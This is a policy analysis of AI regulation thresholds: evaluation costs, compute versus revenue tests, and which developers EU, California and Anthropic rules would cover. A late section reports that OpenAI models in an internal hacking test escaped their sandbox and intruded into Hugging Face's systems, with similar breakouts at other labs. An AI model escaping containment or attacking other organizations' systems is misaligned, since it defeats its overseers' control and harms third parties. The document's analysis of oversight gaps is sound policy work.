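A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 6.9 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. A $500,000 evaluation would add 3.6% to that cost.

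In April 2026, Hugging Face used a price of $2.50 per H100-hour, which raises the cost of the run to about $17 million. That is more than twice Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate but consistent with the European Commission's "tens of millions" of euros. The table shows the cost of testing as a percentage of the chip rental.

| Training compute (FLOP) | $500,000 evaluation, chips at $2 | Chip rental at $2.50 | $500,000 evaluation | $60,000 evaluation | $5,000 evaluation |
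|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 360% | $174,000 | 290% | 35% | 3% |
| 10^24 | 36% | $1.7 million | 29% | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| 10^25 | 3.6% | $17 million | 2.9% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 10^26 | 0.4% | $174 million | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.003% |

The last three columns use the price of $2.50. The $500,000 evaluation is close to The Future Society's figure for internal and external testing at 10^24 FLOP, excluding paperwork. $60,000 would pay for eight runs of nine agentic tests and a comparison of different setups, and $5,000 would pay for one run of each test.

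The change in chip prices makes little difference. The choice of tests matters far more. At 10^23 FLOP, a full evaluation costs almost three times as much as the training run, while a set of automated tests adds 3% to the cost of training. Just below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, even the full evaluation adds only about 3%. Cost is therefore a good reason to exempt a model trained with 10^23 FLOP from expert testing, but a poor one at 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

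The result also depends on what the cost of testing is compared with. The Future Society concluded that compliance would cost only 1.34% of the investment in a 10^24 FLOP model, and called such costs negligible. But it assumed that the developer would buy its chips instead of renting them, and it counted €41 million for a year of staff costs, based on half of OpenAI's 2022 payroll, as part of the investment. Staff costs make up about two thirds of that investment. For a startup that rents its chips at $2.50 an hour, the same compliance bill would equal about half of the rental cost.

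Comparing the cost of testing with chip rental alone exaggerates the burden, however, because startups also pay salaries and run experiments before the final training run. A company with ten employees who cost $200,000 each spends $2 million a year on staff. If it trains one model a year with 10^23 FLOP, a $500,000 evaluation would add about 23% to its combined spending on staff and chips. That is much less than the 290% it would add to chip rental alone, but still enough to change whether the company releases the model. The percentage would be higher for an academic group with a smaller payroll.

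### Starting with the cheap tests

Many tests are public and automated, so they could serve as a cheap first screen for small developers' models. Only models that did well would go on to agentic tests, then to evaluation by experts and, in rare cases, to a trial with human participants.

Suppose that every developer runs a $5,000 set of automated tests, and that 5% of models do well enough to need a $500,000 evaluation. The average cost per model would be

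$5,000 + 0.05 × $500,000 = $30,000

This is 6% of the cost of testing every model fully. But the developers in the 5% would each owe $505,000, far more than the average, unless someone else helped to pay.

Automated tests can be made even cheaper. Hugging Face reports that researchers could cut the computing for HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. For agentic tests, the best general method cuts costs by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. These methods preserve the ranking of models, but a regulator needs to know whether a model is above or below a particular level of danger, and a short test may get that wrong for models near that level.

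The bigger difficulty is choosing the score that triggers the next stage. The evaluation group METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet o3 was one of the models available in the laboratory trial, where AI access did not significantly increase the completion rate. A cutoff at o3's score could therefore require expensive tests for many models that give novices only modest practical help. A higher cutoff would save money but might miss a model that substantially helps people with more training.

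Some tests have also become so easy that they no longer distinguish between strong models. Cisco's chief AI scientist told Axios that there was "a crisis in benchmarking", and that if every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the test. A developer can still use a saturated test to clear a weak model, which is the main purpose of a first screen, but not to measure how dangerous a strong model is.

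Staged testing greatly weakens the argument that testing would ruin small developers. Most of them train models that could probably be cleared at the first stage for a few thousand dollars or less. The argument still applies to the few whose models score high enough to need further testing.

### Access to test material and testers

Some parts of an evaluation are hard to get even for a developer that can pay for them. Question sets about dangerous biology are often private, because the answers are sensitive and because published questions can end up in training data. A small developer may have to ask for access or rely on an outside group to run the test.

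EquiStamp's chief executive told Axios that to buy unpublished software vulnerabilities, the company would have to compete with the Russian and North Korean governments, which bid up prices. A university or small nonprofit may be unwilling to buy in that market even if it has the money.

Hong and colleagues needed a biosafety level 2 laboratory (the second of four levels) for their trial, along with approval from an ethics board and safety training for every participant. Advisers in biosecurity, virology and national security also reviewed the risks of publishing the results. A software startup would have few of these contacts and would probably have to hire a specialist organization to run such a trial.

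Specialists are scarce too. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* rates evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research highly for AI expertise but says they have limited organizational capacity. The large accounting firms have more experience with compliance reviews but little knowledge of frontier AI. An early version of SB 53 delayed mandatory audits until 2030 to allow time for the growth of what the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the "nascent industry of AI auditors." Legislators later dropped the audits. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, was still urging California to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem.

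Evaluators already struggle to keep up with the largest companies. Some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to test a model before release, often through a single connection that they share with other testers and that limits their use of the model. Small developers who publish their models' weights avoid these limits on access, because evaluators can download the model and test it for as long as they like. But these developers would still have to find an evaluator with time. If a law required outside testing of every model, the few experts who test the most capable models could also have to test thousands of harmless ones, unless automated tests cleared most of those first.

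## Which developers fall on each side of the line

A compute threshold exempts any developer whose model falls below it, including large companies that don't need the relief. Training compute measures the size of a single training run, which is only loosely related to the size of the organization that pays for it.

### Five developers

The table compares one model from each of five kinds of developer with the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

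| Developer | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University group: ETH Zurich and EPFL | Apertus 70B (2025) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% | 6% |
| Startup adapting an open-weight model: Nous Research | Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Open-source publisher: Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit | OLMo 2 32B (2025) | 1.2 × 10^24 | 12% | 1% |
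| Well-funded lab with few staff: Inflection AI | Inflection-2 (2023) | About 10^25 | About 100% | About 10% |
| Large company releasing a small model: Google | Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 2.3 × 10^24 | 23% | 2% |

Inflection AI announced its own total. The other figures are calculated as 6 × parameters × training tokens, using the sizes the developers published. For Nous Research, the calculation assumes fine-tuning on 50 billion tokens.

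The two Swiss universities that developed Apertus used nearly three times as much compute as Google used for Gemma. They had access to a national supercomputer, which few academic groups have. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the same training run would cost about $11 million. With 60% more training text, Apertus would have reached the European threshold. A compute threshold gives Google the same exemption as the universities, even though Google could easily afford to test Gemma.

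Whether Nous Research's fine-tuned model exceeds the European threshold depends on whether Meta's compute counts. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, which is well above the threshold. Without Meta's compute, the fine-tuned model is far below it. Under the European Commission's one-third guideline, Nous Research would have to use about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP of its own to become the provider of a new model, which is roughly a hundred times the figure in the table.

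Inflection AI is the hardest case for the claim that compute tracks a developer's size. It raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and had about 70 employees in early 2024, yet its model's training compute was right at the threshold that Europe later chose. At current chip prices, about 13% of that $1.3 billion would pay for a 10^26 FLOP training run.

All five models were trained with less compute than the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Staying below the threshold is poor evidence that a developer is small, although exceeding it is good evidence that the developer has a lot of money, because renting the chips alone costs about $174 million.

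### Andreessen Horowitz's case for revenue

A well-funded developer may still have no lawyers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) makes this objection on behalf of startups, which it calls "Little Tech". In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue that investors give small teams large sums because competitive models are expensive to build, so a threshold based on training puts those teams in the same category as the companies they are trying to challenge. A revenue threshold applies later, when a company has a successful product and can pay for legal staff and auditors.

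In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, a conversation between the same two people, Appenzeller describes AI companies with seven employees, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a background in law or politics. Writing an impact report would be a major distraction for such a company. Appenzeller adds that "a couple of PhD students" sometimes raise more than $100 million.

Appenzeller invests in these startups, so the firm stands to gain financially if they are exempt. Appenzeller also attends their board meetings and knows directly how they work, and the description of their staffing is believable. Whether a compute threshold would cover them can be calculated.

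If a startup spent all of its $100 million on chips at $2.50 an hour, it could perform about 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is almost six times the European threshold and 58% of the American one. But no startup can spend everything on one run. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that as much as 90% of the cost of developing a model comes before the final run, in experiments, data preparation and failed attempts. At that share, the startup would have $10 million left for the final run, enough for 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

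The conversation also makes the European threshold for testing sound much lower than it is. Appenzeller gives 10^23 operations as an example of a number that looks very large, and Perault replies that this is the threshold in the EU AI Act. Only the Act's basic documentation duties start near that level. A training run at the testing threshold costs about $17 million, a hundred times the $174,000 for a run at 10^23 operations, and far fewer startups could afford it.

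The firm's other main objection is that developers now build on each other's work, which makes costs hard to assign. Appenzeller and Perault cite a DeepSeek model made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on the reasoning of another DeepSeek model. They estimate that the final training run cost under $1,000, but that the total is closer to $1 billion if all the related research at both companies is counted. A startup that builds on someone else's model may have no way to find out what that model cost.

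This is a strong argument against thresholds based on total training cost, like the one that New York legislators removed in March 2026. It is weaker against the compute thresholds in Europe, California and New York, under which a startup that adapts another company's model is generally judged by its own compute. According to a16z, the average startup in its portfolio that develops a model builds on an existing one. Those startups would generally be exempt unless they used an enormous amount of compute themselves.

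Revenue is also an imperfect basis for an exemption. It helps show whether a company can pay for testing, but it has no direct connection to whether the company's model is dangerous. A revenue threshold could exempt a lab that has no sales but trains one of the most capable models in the world, and cover a company with large sales that trains only a harmless customer-service model. A developer that gives its model away may never earn much from it, even if millions of people download it.

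Revenue also arrives too late to determine which models should be tested before release. A startup releases its first model before earning revenue from it, so a revenue threshold would exempt that model however capable it was. If the model is open-weight, the developer cannot recall it once revenue passes the threshold.

The level of a threshold matters as much as what it measures. Appenzeller and Perault say that a $100 billion revenue threshold proposed in Texas would probably still separate startups from larger companies. When they wrote in May 2025, it would have exempted OpenAI and Anthropic. They object to a $5 million threshold proposed in Colorado because it would cover many startups.

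Some people would rather regulate harmful uses of AI and leave development alone. That avoids having to sort developers, and it works reasonably well for harms that courts can compensate afterwards. It offers less protection against the rare, severe harms that capability tests are supposed to prevent, because the damage is done by the time anyone has misused the model.

### A fixed threshold covers more developers over time

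Appenzeller calls any number written into a law "a time bomb" because chips keep getting faster. Forecasts support the general point. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute used to train models, projected that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which would be a doubling about every 13 months.

Kumar and Manning, whose forecast for the European threshold appears above, also expected between 45 and 148 models to exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's figures are consistent with that range, since growth at a steady rate from 30 models in 2027 would give between 55 and 110 by then. Both forecasts were made in 2025 and extend the trends of that time. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, so at least one leading company seems to have crossed the threshold less often than its position would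 imply.

The count is rising because companies spend more on training and each dollar buys more computation. The falling price of computation matters most for small developers, because it can bring them over the threshold even if their budgets stay the same. The table starts from the current rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour and assumes that the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, the rate Heim and Koessler cite.

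| Year | Chip rental for 10^25 FLOP | Chip rental for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $17 million | $174 million |
| 2028 | $9 million | $87 million |
| 2030 | $4 million | $43 million |
| 2034 | $1 million | $11 million |

A startup with $10 million to spend on a training run would reach the European threshold in about 2028, but would not reach the American one until after 2034. Startups could therefore lose their exemption much sooner in Europe, unless the European Commission uses its power to raise the threshold.

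a16z suggests a faster change. Appenzeller says that AI chips went from about 4 trillion operations per second to 4 quadrillion in ten years, a thousandfold increase, and expects that a hobbyist will eventually be able to train a model above any fixed threshold. Doubling every two years gives only a 32-fold increase per decade. Part of the difference is that newer chips cost more, and part is that the higher speed refers to less precise arithmetic.

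The two rates lead to very different predictions. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, one chip would need almost 800 years to perform 10^25 operations, the European threshold. A chip a thousand times as fast would need less than ten months. One 32 times as fast would need about 25 years, though a few hundred such chips together would need only weeks.

Appenzeller and Perault also cite a 2023 proposal by the campaign group Pause AI to require government approval for models with more than a billion parameters. Within two years, most commercial models were larger than that. The example shows how quickly a badly chosen threshold can become useless, but this one was very low to begin with. Training a billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the American threshold.

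None of these forecasts gives the number of developers. If 20 large companies each trained ten models above 10^26 FLOP, 200 models would exceed the threshold, but none would come from a small developer. The number of models above the threshold also depends on whether the threshold is fixed. Kumar and Manning estimated that a threshold set at one tenth of the largest training run to date would cover only about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Such a threshold would stay near the frontier, so the smaller developers behind it would remain exempt even as their models improved.

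### Why California added a revenue test

California kept its compute threshold and added a revenue threshold to spare startups that could afford a frontier training run but had few sales and little staff. Legislators first set the revenue threshold in SB 53 at $100 million and later raised it to $500 million. A frontier developer with revenue below that amount has only the basic duties.

Raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million would give one unusually successful startup an extra year below it. a16z describes a company with few employees that reached annualized revenue of $500 million in about 15 months. If the company made its first sale in January and its monthly revenue then rose steadily, it would earn about $200 million in its first calendar year and $600 million in its second. Because California uses revenue from the previous calendar year, the company would exceed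 a $100 million threshold at the start of its second year and a $500 million threshold at the start of its third.

The firm complains that the law would put such a company in the same category as Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but that is true only if the company had also trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A company that earned its $500 million by selling software built on someone else's model would not be a frontier developer.

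Because of the delay, the startup in this example could release a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP during its first two years without publishing a safety framework or summaries of its risk assessments. California accepted this gap to keep duties lighter for new companies.

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it defended the exemption on the ground that startups and smaller companies "are less likely to develop powerful models". That is reasonable for small companies in general, but the revenue test only affects those that have already trained a model above the compute threshold. A better reason to exempt them is that they have less money and staff for compliance, though this doesn't apply to a lab with $2 billion in the bank and no sales.

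A federal draft called the Great American AI Act would go further than California. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft keeps the 10^26 threshold but adds a revenue threshold to the definition of a "frontier developer." A developer below that revenue would fall outside even the basic category, no matter how much compute it had used.

### The dispute over Anthropic's 10^25 line

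In late 2026 the question of whom a threshold catches became a public argument. In June, Anthropic (2026) had published a policy framework that recommended testing, outside evaluation and public risk reports for some developers. A developer would have these duties only if it met both of the following conditions:

- It develops models that require more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

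Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* stated the limit in similar terms and said the rules "should apply only" to models and companies above these levels.

On October 16, Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks attacked it the next day in a post quoted by 24/7 Wall St., writing that some of the ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies" but that the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

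Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded to the wider criticism of the draft a few days later. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he called the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language", referring to the June framework. He concentrated on other objections, including the draft's limits on state law and the difficulty of blocking a dangerous model.

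Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a letter. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the letter as a renewed request for rules on all frontier companies. According to EconoTimes, Sacks argued that smaller firms and independent developers could face costs that better-funded laboratories would absorb more easily. This is a version of the familiar charge that leading companies write rules to suit themselves.

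Who is right depends on whether the draft bill kept the second condition. If it did, a startup could train a model with 10^25 FLOP and have no duties under the bill until it had large AI revenues or an enormous research budget. If the bill relied on compute alone, Sacks would be right that it would cover more startups as chips got cheaper. Cimino's description implies that the bill followed the framework, but this is weaker evidence than the wording of the definition, especially since Cimino also said that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted.

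The Future Society estimates that complying with strict European rules for a 10^25 FLOP model would cost about €1 million. That is more than a fifth of a year's sales for a startup that sells $5 million a year, but about 0.2% for a company that sells $600 million.

The next table applies three rules to four imaginary developers. The California column refers to the full duties of a large frontier developer, and the last column uses the definition in Anthropic's June framework.

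| Developer | EU AI Act | California | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup: 3 × 10^25 FLOP, $5 million in AI sales, $100 million in research spending | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Lab with few staff: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, no sales, $1.5 billion in research spending | Covered | Basic duties only | Covered |
| Growing company: 2 × 10^25 FLOP, $600 million in AI sales | Covered | Exempt | Covered |
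| Large company: 5 × 10^24 FLOP, $100 billion in AI sales | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

Sacks's prediction about "most of Silicon Valley" is hard to defend under the framework's definition. The revenue figure rises with inflation, so ordinary price increases would not gradually bring in smaller companies. As computing gets cheaper, the compute condition will exclude fewer developers, but the financial condition will still exclude those with modest sales and research budgets.

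Sacks has a stronger case about the growing company in the third row. Its model uses a fiftieth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP that he associates with leading models, yet the company would still have to hire an independent evaluator and publish a risk report every six months. It could very likely pay for this, so whether the requirements are excessive depends on how dangerous a model of that size can be.

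The second row shows an advantage over California's approach, because the alternative test of $1 billion in research spending covers a lab with a lot of capital and nothing to sell. A smaller lab could still avoid it. Inflection AI, for example, could have stayed below both financial limits by spreading its $1.3 billion over two years.

The cost of the draft bill's audits is also uncertain. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the draft required third-party evaluation but set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. If Bullock was right, the audits would cost small companies less than Sacks feared but would also reveal less about the models.

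Anthropic's framework recommends that a government agency review the criteria for who is covered at least once a year, and says a capability threshold may become necessary if dangerous models start to take less compute to train. It also reduces the advantage that a purely model-based threshold gives to a company like Google, by recommending that a covered developer's regular risk reports discuss all the models it serves to outside users, including those trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. A startup with an identical small model would not have to report on it.

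## Capable general models trained with little compute

The argument for exempting models below a compute threshold is that they are very unlikely to be dangerous. For general-purpose models, this was a reasonable assumption in 2023, when the largest models were usually also the most capable. It is much weaker by late 2026, because developers can make a model more capable in several ways that add little or nothing to its training compute.

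### The objection in 2024

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of the research arm of the AI company Cohere, concluded that compute thresholds, as governments had set them, were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The relationship between compute and capability keeps changing, so a threshold chosen to fit one year's models will misclassify later ones.

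Hooker compares Falcon 180B, an open-weight model from September 2023, with Llama 3 8B, which Meta released seven months later. Falcon 180B took about 6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth as much, but scored higher on a public leaderboard. A threshold between the two would have exempted Llama 3 8B even though it was the stronger model.

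A few months before Hooker, *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, made an economic version of the argument. Banks regulated by size generally still want to grow, but compute is an expense that AI developers want to reduce even without a law, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a similar worry, that companies will deliberately stay just under 10^26 FLOP.

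The newsletter predicted that legislators would face two bad options. If they raised the threshold along with the frontier, smaller developers would soon reach the same capabilities below it. If they left it at 10^26 FLOP, it would eventually cover much of the industry. American legislators have left it there, but so far it has not covered as much of the industry as predicted. Efficiency improved so quickly that in 2026 one of the leading companies still trained most of its new models below the threshold.

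### Four ways to raise capability

Better algorithms and data let a model learn more from each operation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) analyzed more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

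Small models seem to have gained much less than that average. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the period's main innovations and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain, although earlier work had put the total at about 22,000-fold. Most of the difference came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with compute. An academic group training with 10^22 FLOP has therefore benefited less from better algorithms than a company training with just under 10^26.

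Distillation transfers ability from a large model to a small one. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek tested this by training a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its R1 model. The distilled model solved 72.6% of the problems in a competition for American high-school students, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. When DeepSeek instead trained the same small model by trial and error, without R1's examples, it solved 47%.

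Alibaba used about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train the original Qwen model. If DeepSeek's examples totaled 10 billion tokens, distillation added about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the original amount. The combined compute is well below the European and American thresholds. The three state laws don't mention the compute used to train the larger model.

Developers can also train an existing model further. DeepSeek did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Its base model's score on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek later reported that this stage took about 101,000 chip-hours, less than 4% of the roughly 2.8 million used to train the base model. By the usual formula, the base model took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold.

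A count of total compute includes this extra training but greatly understates its effect. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) describes a similar weakness in pretraining loss, which some researchers at the leading companies want to use to limit the pace of AI development. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the main training run, so it leaves out the effect of the reinforcement learning that teaches the model to write code and solve science problems. The legal count also depends on who does the training, because a startup that further trains another company's model is generally judged by its own compute.

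The fourth way is to use more computation when the model answers. DeepSeek had the model from the previous experiment attempt each problem 64 times and took the most common answer. The model's score rose from 71% to 86.7% with no further training. None of the four laws counts this computation toward the threshold, and once the weights are public, the developer doesn't control how much of it users apply. A user with a large budget can get better results from a model than its developer did before release.

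All of DeepSeek's results come from mathematics problems with answers that software can check. Software can also check hacking attempts, because an attempt to break into a computer either works or fails, and the model can try again. The same methods may add less in laboratory biology, where a model cannot easily find out whether its advice would have worked. These experiments are therefore better evidence that small general models can become capable hackers than that they can help someone make a virus.

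### How quickly the compute requirement falls

If the compute needed for some capability falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26 / r^t after t years. The time until it takes only 10^25 FLOP is

t = log 10 / log r

For a threefold yearly fall, this is 1 / 0.477, or about 2.1 years. For a tenfold fall, it is one year.

| Yearly fall | FLOP needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to reach 10^25 |
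|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 4-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.7 years |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^23 | 1 year |

The first row uses the slow end of the range that Ho and colleagues estimated, and the second is close to their central estimate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that the rate had reached about fourfold a year.

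Progress has probably sped up since. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. This doesn't convert directly into a row of the table, because OpenAI's models also improve with more compute and the measurement used only OpenAI's code. But it makes threefold look more like a cautious estimate than a central one.

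Cheaper chips add to the savings from needing less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year and the price of computation halves every two years, a capability that now costs $174 million in chip rental would cost about $8 million after 2.1 years, which a startup could afford.

The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP then would need 3.7 × 10^24 three years later, which is less than the two Swiss universities used for Apertus. Apertus may still be less capable than the models the order was meant to cover, because leading companies keep many of their best methods secret and the universities had to work with published ones. Small developers get new algorithms late, which supports exempting them, but the threshold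 also exempts a company that has all the latest methods and trains below it.

Legislation moves slowly compared with these rates. The amendments that narrowed SB 53 removed a power for the Attorney General to make adjustments by regulation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, some of which an earlier version would have covered. The yearly recommendation to the legislature remains, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law for lacking a way to update itself. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a model of fixed size just under the threshold could gain as much during a year of legislative delay as it would from three times the training compute.

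### Frontier Claude models below 10^26 FLOP

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company uses. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, he said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and some with considerably less. He attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. As AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, progress could speed up even if training runs don't get much larger.

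The strongest Claude models may still be above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods introduced in 2026 were worth roughly a threefold increase in compute. If both guesses are right, a developer using the new methods could match Fable 5.0 with about 10^26 FLOP, which would put an equally capable successor right at the threshold within about a year of Fable 5.0's training.

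Under California's law, a large developer does not need a safety framework or release report for a model below the compute threshold, even if it has trained others above it. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). An exemption meant to spare startups the cost of testing weak models therefore also covers very capable models built by one of the richest companies in the industry. The exemption saves Anthropic very little, since the company already tests its models and publishes the results. But the public loses the legal guarantee that Anthropic will continue to do so, and a competitor with equally efficient methods could decide not to.

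The gap is smaller in Europe, where the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American one. McCandlish said that the 10^25 threshold Anthropic has recommended since June would cover more Claude models and might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because it believes its training is more efficient than theirs. At least some of the models that the American laws exempt therefore exceed the European threshold. Other companies keep their totals secret, so outsiders don't know how many of their leading models also fall between the two thresholds.

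### Why California's law did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal test of their hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. California's law was in force, but the incident did not trigger it. The three possible explanations are the models' training compute, the level of harm, and the fact that OpenAI was only using the models internally.

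The harm requirement is enough to explain the result. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two, theft of or tampering with a model's weights and loss of control of a model, count only if they result in death or bodily injury. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The intrusion resembles a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists as one kind of catastrophic risk, but nothing in the public accounts suggests harm on the scale the definition requires.

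The remaining kind of incident, which requires no injury, occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law makes an exception for evaluations designed to bring out that behavior, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that it "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running. That reading is open to argument, because OpenAI wanted to measure how well the models could hack and never asked them to escape or to attack another company. Even without the exception, the state would have had to find both deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk.

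The law covers incidents that involve internal use of a model. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a developer's incident report must include whether the incident involved internal use of a frontier model. The legislative digest in the California Legislature's *SB 53* also describes confidential summaries that large developers must submit on catastrophic risks from internal use. But developers do not have to publish a report on a model until they release it.

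Even with a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or none at all, OpenAI would have had no duty to report the intrusion unless the deception provision applied. Pho reports that the state based its decision on the reporting threshold for incidents, and nobody died or was injured. According to IT之家, McCandlish says the incident escaped regulation because of the compute threshold. That could be part of the explanation, since an incident has to involve a frontier model, and OpenAI has not published how much compute it used for the models in question.

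OpenAI's proposal for fixing the law focuses on harm and the stage of development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for behavior that could breach another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover an intrusion like the one in July even if no injury had occurred. But if the law kept its current definition of a frontier model, the same intrusion by a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would still go unreported.

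In November, a report commissioned by Governor Newsom recommended expanding incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). That month, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI without waiting for a new statute, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to a hack involving its AI agent, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The state can sue a developer regardless of the size of its model, but only after harm has occurred.

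### Large models as an early warning

Defenders of thresholds reply that dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models, so testing those models shows what smaller ones will be able to do later. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that better algorithms and cheaper chips let more developers reach a given capability, but also let the biggest spenders reach new ones. The biggest spenders can therefore stay ahead even as everyone else improves. Governments can use the time before other developers catch up to prepare defenses or slow the spread of the most dangerous capabilities.

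Distillation fits this account well, because the stronger model must exist before a small model can learn from it. Extra computation at the time of answering also fits, because a large company can usually afford more of it than anyone else. Algorithmic improvements fit less well. A company with unusually efficient methods can reach a new capability with less compute than a rival needs, and McCandlish's disclosure suggests that this has happened. In that case, a compute threshold directs the tests at the largest models, although the most dangerous model may be smaller.

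The warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI disclosed the July intrusion, and Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. No law required these disclosures. KQED points out that nobody in Sacramento or Washington knows how often such incidents happen at companies that don't disclose them. In a Carnegie report, Ziosi and coauthors urge California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

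Even if everyone hears a warning, they may not have long to act on it. The lag between closed and open-weight models is a natural measure of this time, because anyone can use open-weight models without the developer's permission. Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on a combination of benchmarks. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

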